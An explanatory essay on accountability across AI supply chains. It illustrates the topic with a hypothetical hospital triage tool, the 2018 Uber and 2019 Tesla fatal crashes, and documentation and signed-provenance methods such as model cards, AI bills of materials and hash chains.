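# Accountability along the AI value chain: who answers for an AI system, from training data to use

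## What accountability requires when many organisations build one system

An AI system usually passes through several organisations before anyone uses it. One company supplies data, a second trains a model on it, a third builds the model into a product, and a hospital, an employer or a government office uses the product on people. These organisations form the *AI value chain*, which many writers call the supply chain. An organisation is *upstream* of another if it is closer to the data and the model, and *downstream* if it is closer to the people the system affects. A *developer* builds a model or a system, and a *deployer* uses one under its own authority. EU law defines *deployer* and *provider* more precisely.

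When such a system harms someone or breaks a rule, somebody has to answer for the step that went wrong, and outsiders need a way to check what each organisation did. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers both. It makes everyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system accountable according to their role. It also calls for them to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later find out which of these led to an outcome. The principle doesn't specify how to do this when the roles are split among six or seven organisations.

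### One triage tool, from data to monitoring

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital buys a triage tool, a program that sorts emergency department arrivals by urgency. A nurse types a short note on each patient, and the tool uses the note, age, pulse and blood pressure to propose one of five queues. The vendor is a small software firm that has never trained its own language model. It pays for access to a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and that many companies build into their products, and adapts it with old emergency records.

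| Step | Organisation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Other hospitals | Which patients' anonymised records to release, and from which years |
| Labelling | A contractor | How to mark each old case as urgent or not urgent |
| Training the general-purpose model | The model developer | Which text to train on, which uses to permit, when to replace a version |
| Running the model | A cloud company | Where the model runs and which logs to keep |
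| Adapting | The software vendor | What the tool should predict, and which trial version counts as the best |
| Use | The hospital | Which patients to sort with it, and when a nurse may overrule it |
| Monitoring | The hospital and the vendor | Which errors to report, and to whom |

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and three colleagues, describes a similar order. Someone formulates the problem and assembles a dataset, others choose a model, train it many times and select the best version, and another group monitors it in use. *What's my role?* (2024) lists more participants for safety-critical systems. Several organisations may gather and curate the training data, and suppliers, project managers, operators, investors and regulators all have some part.

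Now suppose the tool sends an eighty-year-old woman with a heart attack to the slow queue because her note mentions nausea and tiredness but no chest pain. The old records may have included few patients like her. The contractor may have marked cases as urgent only if they ended in intensive care. The vendor may have picked the version with the best average accuracy, which can hide poor results for a small group. The model developer may have replaced the underlying model a month earlier, and the hospital may have discouraged nurses from overruling the tool. Two or three of these together could be enough to cause the error. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* points out that bias can enter with the choice of dataset and grow during model selection. A search for one faulty step may therefore fail even if everyone cooperates.

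### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, the body to which the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In everyday speech, "accountable" often means little more than conscientious. Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed his definition as a narrower, testable meaning.

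The actor may be a person or an organisation; the forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself, so an ombudsman who can only publish findings still counts as a forum if others may act on the findings. But Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only giving information by choice.

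The hospital might, for example, describe the triage tool on its website. Bovens treats such transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because no particular body has to read the page, question it or act on it. If a health inspector can demand the test results, question the staff and order the hospital to switch the tool off, the hospital is accountable to the inspector. The vendor may not be, because each accountability relation joins one actor to one forum. An inspector with powers only over the hospital cannot hold the five organisations behind the tool to account.

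Bovens defined accountability with European public bodies in mind, and later writers applied his definition to software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* turns it into four questions to be answered for each system: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A company may be accountable even if it is not at fault, because it is the one able to explain the system or because it has the money to compensate those harmed.

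Accountability is easily confused with liability and responsibility. In the OECD's usage, *liability* refers to adverse legal consequences, while *responsibility* can mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome, inside or outside the law. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides responsibility further. An actor can be a cause of an event, hold tasks or duties that come with a role, be liable to a legal sanction, or be morally responsible. In the triage case, these may fall on different parties. The labelling contractor may be a cause of the error without having broken any duty, while the nurse has a duty to watch the queue even though the error began much earlier in the chain. The paper also proposes criteria for a fair duty, including that its holder can actually carry it out with the support available. A nurse who has a minute for each patient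 and knows nothing about the model can hardly be the safeguard against its errors, even if the hospital's procedure gives her that role.

### Answerability, auditability and four kinds of record

Bovens's definition describes a single accountability relation, and a value chain needs one at every step. In 2019, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with two government bodies to publish official guidance on AI ethics for the British public sector. The institute's *Accountability in AI* splits accountability into two parts.

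*Answerability* concerns who must justify a decision. The institute asks for a "continuous chain of human responsibility", from the first steps of design to the results of the system, and it expects the people in that chain to explain both the result and the process behind it in plain language. It insists on humans because a statistical model cannot give an account of itself. *Auditability* concerns how anyone can hold those people to account. Builders and users have to show that they worked responsibly, and others have to be able to check. For this the institute asks teams to keep four kinds of record:

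- information that lets someone monitor how soundly and diligently the team worked;
- the names of the accountable parties, both in the team and among the suppliers of bought-in components;
- the governance actions (reviews and approvals, for instance) across the whole project;
- the provenance of the data, meaning its origin and history, and what the team did with it from collection to deployment.

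The guidance also distinguishes accountability before the event from accountability after it. In its example of accountability before the event, a team deciding which features of the data to use logs who took part in the decision and why they chose as they did. In its example of accountability after the event, a job applicant asks whether a résumé filter discriminated against them. The filter's users then draw on the logs to show what they did to reduce bias, and explain the factors behind the rejection. The institute wants teams to give priority to the work beforehand and treats the later kind as a fallback, which still depends on the reasons having been recorded earlier.

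The guidance is written for a "project team", which makes it awkward to apply to the triage tool. The hospital and the vendor each have such a team, but the model developer selected its training text without either of them, so neither can log the reasons for that choice. Of the four kinds of record, only the list of accountable parties explicitly covers suppliers, and it can cover only those the team knows about.

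### Why the chain breaks

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* restates the four levels at which she saw it operate. First, companies produce software without any one person making all the decisions. Second, separate groups within a company write separate modules and add modules from elsewhere. Third, the finished program depends on other programs. Fourth, the program runs on hardware, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed. Machine learning adds to the problem because a team often starts from a trained model that many people have already helped build.

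Nissenbaum named three further barriers: people accept errors as inevitable "bugs", they blame the computer, and software firms claim ownership while refusing liability. The first has become harder to rebut, because if a vendor promises 94% accuracy and the tool delivers it, the vendor can attribute any wrong answer to the expected 6%.

Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the official at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. Courts often hold the organisation to account, which saves them from having to identify individuals. Bovens finds holding each individual to account the most morally defensible. All four ways suit a single organisation better than a chain of them, because the hospital, the vendor and the model developer have no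 common superior who could take the blame and no joint legal identity that a court could hold liable.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that most work on accountability looks at one organisation at a time, whereas the behaviour of a modern system comes from several organisations, each of which controls its own component and offers it to the others as a service. The organisations therefore depend on one another, and a fault in one component can affect the systems that use it. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it inherits the weakness. Customers may notice only when something odd happens, and may then struggle to trace the cause. The dependence is also unequal. The triage vendor needs the model developer far more than the developer needs any one vendor,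 so the developer can dictate the contract.

AI value chains also change. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, one service detects a face in a video and calls a second service to identify the person, which may then trigger an alert in a third. Who takes part depends on the data, so the full chain may become visible only after it has produced its result. Suppliers also update their models, change their terms and withdraw products.

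Their best-known idea is the *accountability horizon*, the limit beyond which an actor cannot see who else is in its supply chain or what they do. An organisation generally knows its direct partners, perhaps their partners as well, and little beyond. In the triage case, the hospital may never have heard of the labelling contractor, and the model developer may not know that any hospital relies on its model. This seriously hampers risk assessment, which requires knowing how the developer built the model and the setting in which the deployer uses it. Often no single organisation knows both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from combining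 several components, so they first appear in use.

Some of this lack of visibility benefits the companies concerned. According to Cobbe and colleagues, firms that sell AI services write contracts that disclaim legal accountability while reserving the right to change or cancel the service, and they move work such as labelling to countries with weaker labour and privacy rules. Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to see further along the chain, including bank-style identity checks on customers and tracking data flows between companies, but do not expect these to solve the problem easily. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* is more optimistic, treating the tracing of harm through reused models as a technical challenge that engineers can address. The two positions are compatible, since tracing is feasible where every organisation keeps and shares records, and visibility is limited largely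 because organisations have little reason to do either. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which few organisations keep robust records and each can plausibly point to another. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes such gaps between organisations in its framework of nine conditions under which accountability fails.

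### What engineers say about their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI, including machine learning engineers, researchers and project managers, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The participants did not deny that AI can do harm, but they almost always thought that somebody at another point in the chain should deal with it.

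One participant, far upstream, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer went on to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a translation demo from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had built it, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further downstream, the technical lead at a virtual reality firm with defence clients distrusted the hardware platform his product ran on, and was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

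In a situation similar to the triage case, a student interviewed while building cancer detection software could not judge the limits of his X-ray images because he did not know how the machines produced them. Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation would have solved this, as he was in no position to interpret it. Their doubt is an objection to the idea that records alone can keep a chain of accountability intact, because someone downstream has to understand them.

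The authors trace the attitude to *modularity*, dividing software into self-contained parts so that each programmer can ignore the inside of the others. This is sound engineering, but it also encourages people to regard harm as outside their module. Growth has a similar effect. One participant knew all his current clients but did not see how he could keep track of ten thousand. Other pressures, above all reputation, led people to take harm into account. One company had cancelled a contract after press reports about how the customer was using its software. At another, an engineer watched a prospective client's videos of garment workers on fifteen-hour shifts, and her team gave the job such low priority that the client went away.

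Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people, all but one of them men, whom they found partly through their own contacts, so the study cannot show how common these views are. The engineers also described their influence as they saw it, and some may have had more than they thought. Despite these limits, Widder and Nafus argue that checklists asking each engineer to foresee every use assume knowledge of the whole chain that nobody has. They would rather build on obligations between people who actually deal with one another.

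### How large the chain is

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) provide the largest map so far of the links between organisations. They started from 36 suppliers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and ran Google searches on each for every month from November 2022 onwards, using keywords such as "partnership", "licensing" and "acquisition". A program downloaded the pages it could reach. A language model then read each page twice and extracted pairs of linked organisations, the type of link and the evidence for it. By October 2026 they had collected more than 13,000 documents and identified about 9,700 organisations. A stricter filter, which drops names that rarely appear, leaves 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links.

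When 50 of the extracted links were checked by hand against the original pages, 45 were right in every field. Of the other five, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one was an established deal that the program had listed as proposed. The sample is small, but it suggests that most links in the dataset match the source documents.

The organisations form a network rather than a line. One company can hold several positions at once. A cloud company, for example, may rent out computing power, train its own models and sell applications, which puts it upstream of a firm in one deal and downstream of the same firm in another. Partnerships have no direction. Data from users flows back to improve the models upstream, and sometimes one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. In such a loop, the terms upstream and downstream lose their meaning.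 Even a simple connection may have an intermediary, as when ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

Public documents omit confidential contracts, and press releases may overstate a deal or leave out its drawbacks. The searches were in English, paywalls blocked some pages, and coverage gets thinner further from the 36 starting points. Such a map will tend to miss the link between a regional hospital and a small software vendor, even though the patient depends on it. Another problem, which any court or regulator would recognise, is deciding where one organisation ends. Google DeepMind can count as a separate organisation, as part of Google, or as part of Alphabet, and the choice changes who is said to answer for what.

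### Rules to check against, and five questions

A forum needs something to judge conduct against. *Code* is a convenient word for any set of stated rules that can serve this purpose. Codes differ in who writes them and how firmly they bind. A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators enforce it. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because it rests on detailed legal standards. A code of practice spells out how to meet a broader duty, and organisations often adopt it voluntarily. A technical standard sets a shared procedure or measure, which a contract or law may make compulsory. A company's own policy binds only the company, which can rewrite it.

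*Conformity* means that an organisation did what the code requires and has evidence to show it. A vendor that followed its testing policy in full but kept no results cannot show conformity. A vendor can also show full conformity to a policy that requires very little.

People also disagree about where along the chain the main duties should lie. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), sets out both sides, drawing on opinions the agency collected. Developers make the early decisions and know things that nobody else knows. Deployers choose the setting, which strongly influences the actual effects, and they may alter the model. For this reason, one respondent, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers. The agency preferred to hold both accountable,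 with information about intended uses passing downstream and information about changes and real effects passing back up. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the regulated user as the main responsible party but give others a share according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Both proposals rely on an old condition of blame, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, that it makes no sense to blame people for events over which they had no control.

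Any inquiry therefore starts with control and knowledge. Combined with the Turing Institute's records and Bovens's forum, these give five questions that apply to a road accident or a statute as well as to a hospital tool.

1. **Who controlled the step?** The vendor decided what the triage tool should predict, though it had no say over when the model underneath would change.
2. **Who knew?** The contractor knew its own labelling rule. Whether the hospital knew it depends on what the organisations between them passed on.
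3. **What did they record?** A note from the time, with a name and a reason, is worth more than a reconstruction after a death.
4. **Who checked?** The answer may be the organisation itself, a paying customer, a hired auditor or a public authority, and they differ in how much they can see and how free they are to report it.
5. **What followed?** It may be a fine, compensation, a corrected model or nothing at all. It also matters who bore the consequence, since a penalty on the hospital leaves a bad labelling rule in place unless the hospital can make its suppliers change it.

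## The Uber and Tesla crashes: how fault was divided between driver and company

Cars that partly drive themselves record so much data that investigators can often reconstruct a crash to a fraction of a second. Investigators used such records to establish most of what happened in two fatal crashes, one in Arizona in 2018 and one in Florida in 2019, but the legal outcomes differed. Arizona prosecutors convicted only the woman behind the wheel, while a Florida jury assigned a third of the fault to the manufacturer. Much of the difference came from the kind of forum that heard each case and which parties were before it.

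### Tempe, 2018: the last six seconds

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental driving system. A paid operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

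The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained a full set of sensor data and video from Uber. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
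| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | With lidar data, the classification alternates between "other" and vehicle |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
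| 1.2 | It changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel; the car is travelling at 39 mph |

An object's past positions helped the software predict its path, but the software discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. After each reclassification, it treated Herzberg as a new object and predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

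Uber designed the pause in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited one second to verify the hazard or let the operator take over, but it didn't signal to the operator that this second had begun. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

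The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to be off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test with a crash dummy also suggested that the standard car would have avoided her or hit her much more slowly.

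Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still prevent the crash.

### Who was at fault, and who was prosecuted

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department as factors.

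Uber had originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. In autumn 2017, after a tablet had simplified the logging, it cut this to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. They had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

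No one outside Uber had assessed these arrangements either. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. The federal road safety regulator invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but it neither required nor evaluated them.

Prosecutors charged only the driver. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. She also doubted that the collision video showed what a driver would have seen, and recommended an expert analysis. The case then went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

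Vasquez, the Uber's backup driver, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor told the court that her only job had been to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take precautions and that, without a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

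The camera showed where Vasquez's eyes went but not the lower part of the console, so even this unusually complete record left unclear what she was looking at. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, she was still looking away from the road, but partly because of a phone her employer had given her.

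Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, and the company reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family, but no court ruled on its decisions about staffing and braking. The NTSB had examined those decisions more closely than anyone, but its role is to find causes and recommend improvements, not to assign blame. Federal law also bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. In Bovens's terms, the NTSB could question Uber and judge its conduct, but others had to impose any consequences. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona still had not changed its testing rules.

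### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for the failure of an automated system despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and, indirectly, the people who designed and managed it.

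Elish developed the idea from older accidents. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

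Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents, not after every failure. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The Tempe crash fits that description. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator, Vasquez, were possible. Broadcasters repeatedly showed the clip of her looking down. Five years later, she was the only person convicted of a crime over the crash, although Uber had designed the braking delay, removed the second operator and reviewed little of the footage from inside its cars.

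But Vasquez could have taken control at any moment. She had accepted a job that consisted mainly of watching the road, and she had been told not to use a phone. The Air France pilots were trying to save their aircraft, whereas she was looking away from the road. A driver who takes on a duty to watch the road and then fails to do so bears some of the fault, even if the employer has made the duty harder.

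Vasquez's share of the fault depends on whether her distraction was a free choice or a predictable result of the job. Research cited by the NTSB found that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The agency called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This would mitigate her fault, but streaming a programme for the whole trip is more than a lapse of attention. The predictability of such distraction counts more heavily against Uber, which could have foreseen the problem across its whole fleet. Elish's concept explains why the criminal case ended with Vasquez, even if she deserved her conviction.

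### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. This driver-assistance system steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

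McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the company's usual defence in such cases, which is to blame the driver. This defence had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. In this case, Tesla also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The court nevertheless held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective, and let the main claims go to trial.

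According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, and that its means of keeping drivers attentive were inadequate. Critics had also long argued that the name "Autopilot" led people to expect more than the system could do.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the remaining 67% to McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the sums that Tesla has to pay:

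| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

Tesla's share of the compensation was a third of a total of about $129 million. The jury also imposed punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, on Tesla alone. Tesla therefore received by far the larger penalty, although it had the smaller share of the fault. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), jurors deciding on punitive damages were instructed to consider how much Tesla knew of the danger, how serious its misconduct was and how much money it had, without setting a sum that would destroy the company.

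Tesla said during the litigation that it did not have key crash data from the car. As The Washington Post reported in August 2025, an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car, and Tesla acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers all along. The company denied hiding it deliberately. The plaintiffs had depended on Tesla to tell them which records existed, and they obtained the data only because they still had the chip and could pay someone to read it. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber gave the data to a public investigator. EU product liability law now provides for court-ordered disclosure of evidence, which addresses part of this problem, but an order is of little use if the company searches badly or denies having the file.

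The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on CarComplaints.com, Tesla had objected to evidence about other crashes and argued that a reckless driver did not make the company reckless. Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending later that month, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems had failed in committee in March.

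The moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. Tesla's defence would have put all the blame on McGee, the nearest human, and the jury did assign him most of it. But McGee had considerable control over the car, and the jury also held Tesla partly responsible. A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, whereas the criminal court in Arizona only had to decide whether Vasquez had committed an offence.

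It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School notes that a driver suing Tesla with the same split of fault would have recovered nothing in most states.

### What a human overseer needs

Many AI systems depend on a person to catch their errors, and the EU AI Act legally requires human oversight for some of them. Porter and colleagues judge whether a duty is fair by whether its holder can carry it out. That test needs more detail before anyone can apply it to a person overseeing an AI system. The accidents suggest that such a person needs information, time, authority and training to carry out the duty.

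An overseer needs to know both the situation and what the machine is doing. Vasquez had a clear view of a lit road from the moment the radar detected Herzberg. But the tablet beside her showed only the route and the car's movement, so even an attentive operator would not have known that the software kept reclassifying the object ahead or was holding back the brakes.

In the Uber crash, an operator watching the road had two to four seconds to react, but one waiting for the car's alert had a fifth of a second, too little for almost any useful response. Uber's design therefore worked only if the operator never relied on the alert. Elish describes a similar weakness in aviation, where regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people perform badly in sudden handovers.

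Authority means being both able and free to stop the system. Vasquez could disengage it by touching the brake or turning the wheel, but Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which encouraged them to wait. She had no say over the second operator or Volvo's emergency braking, so it would be unfair to hold her accountable for either.

Uber's training programme lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Elish cites research showing that the skills taught in such training fade when automation does most of the work, as may have happened to the Air France pilots. A private buyer like McGee gets no comparable training and learns what the system can do largely from its name, marketing and warnings.

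By these standards, Vasquez had enough of each to answer for not watching the road. Uber still had to answer for giving one person a monitoring task that people are known to do badly, with almost no supervision. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Pennsylvania, where the new tests took place, had by then published guidance in which it asked developers how they would deal with inattentive operators. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application.

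## Tracing a model back to its data: documentation, lineage and signed records

Uber's test car logged what its software did in the seconds before the Tempe crash, so investigators could reconstruct the sequence. The history of how a model was built is harder to recover. If the triage tool puts older women with heart attacks in the slow queue, the cause may be a labelling rule that a contractor chose years earlier. Nobody can work out that rule from the finished model, which is a file of numbers, often billions of them. Whoever chooses the rule has to write it down at the time, and every later organisation in the chain has to pass that record on.

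Traceability depends on such records, which range from documents written for human readers to signed statements that a computer can check.

### Datasheets and model cards

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, in which the makers of a dataset describe its contents, collection method, intended use and terms of use. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the *model card*, a short document on a model's intended use, performance and limitations. The format then moved with its creators to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A card there has free text and machine-readable labels for details such as the licence and the training data. The sections on bias and risk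 are optional.

A datasheet for the old emergency records could have included the number of women over 75 and the contractor's definition of "urgent", and the vendor might have spotted a problem from either one.

The maker writes both documents, and usually nobody else confirms them. Anyone who has the model can test the card's claims about performance, but a reader who doesn't have the training data must take the card's description of it on trust.

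### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It is used mainly for security. When someone finds a flaw in a component, every organisation with a list can check whether it is affected. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, as two of the dominant formats. Ordinary lists cover code but not the data and training that shape a model, so both formats now have extensions for AI.

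In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum that such a list should contain. The entry for each model gives its producer, version, licence, training methods and lineage, meaning the earlier model it came from. The entry for each dataset gives its origin, how its makers collected and labelled it, and whether it includes personal or sensitive data. The list's author signs it but need not be the producer. A hospital could draw up a list for a tool it has bought, though it would have to mark many details as "unknown".

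The guidance is voluntary, and because its purpose is security, it is of limited use for accountability. The Alan Turing Institute asks for four kinds of record. Of these, a bill of materials covers where the data came from and names some of the responsible parties, but it has no place to record why a choice was made or who approved it.

Filling in these lists by hand is slow. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that drafts them in SPDX format, partly by taking data from the software that manages training and partly by having a language model write entries. The entries written by the language model need checking, because those based on a poor model card will repeat its mistakes in a more official-looking form.

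### Signatures and attestations

The document still needs a link to the file it describes, and a *cryptographic hash* provides one. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one digit in one patient's record changes most of them. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

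A *digital signature* ties the hash to a signer. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that does this for models of any size. According to NVIDIA, which signs the models in its public catalogue, the signer lists the hashes of all the model's files, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its settings. The signature covers the whole list, so the check fails if someone swaps a single file.

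The tool can also use Sigstore, a service that saves developers from managing secret keys and records each signature in a public log. Anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files (Google, 2025). A valid signature from a stranger proves very little, so the person checking still has to know whose signature to expect.

An *attestation* is a signed statement that someone carried out a given step on a given file, for example "we fine-tuned model A on dataset B, and the result is model C". Software engineers have established tools for this, including in-toto, which records build steps, and SLSA, which rates how mature a build process is. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers sign models but that checking the signatures at download is still manual, so a signature protects the hospital only if someone remembers to check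 it.

### A chain of four signed files

Suppose the triage vendor had downloaded a model with published weights instead of paying for access to one. Four files would then link the original data to the hospital. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Step | File | Hash | Signer | What the signed statement refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training text | 4f2a | Data supplier | Where and when the supplier collected the text |
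| Training run | General-purpose model | 91c7 | Model developer | Dataset 4f2a and the training program |
| Fine-tuning | Triage model | d3e0 | Software vendor | Model 91c7 and the emergency records, 68b5 |
| Deployment | Compressed copy | 0a9d | Software vendor | Model d3e0 and the compression settings |

After a patient's death, a health inspector copies the file from the hospital's server and computes its hash. If the hash is 0a9d, the file is the one the vendor signed. The vendor's statement refers to a file with the hash d3e0, so the inspector asks for that file, computes its hash, and continues this way back to the training text.

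This procedure exposes tampering. If an intruder had altered the copy on the server, its hash would no longer be 0a9d. If the vendor had added more older women to the emergency records after the death and presented the result as the original, the hash would no longer be 68b5. If the vendor had then issued a new statement to match, the public log would still hold the old one. These checks work only if someone has kept the files, because nobody can rebuild a deleted dataset from its hash.

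Lawfulness is beyond the reach of any such check. Stolen patient records have a hash like any others, and a thief can sign them.

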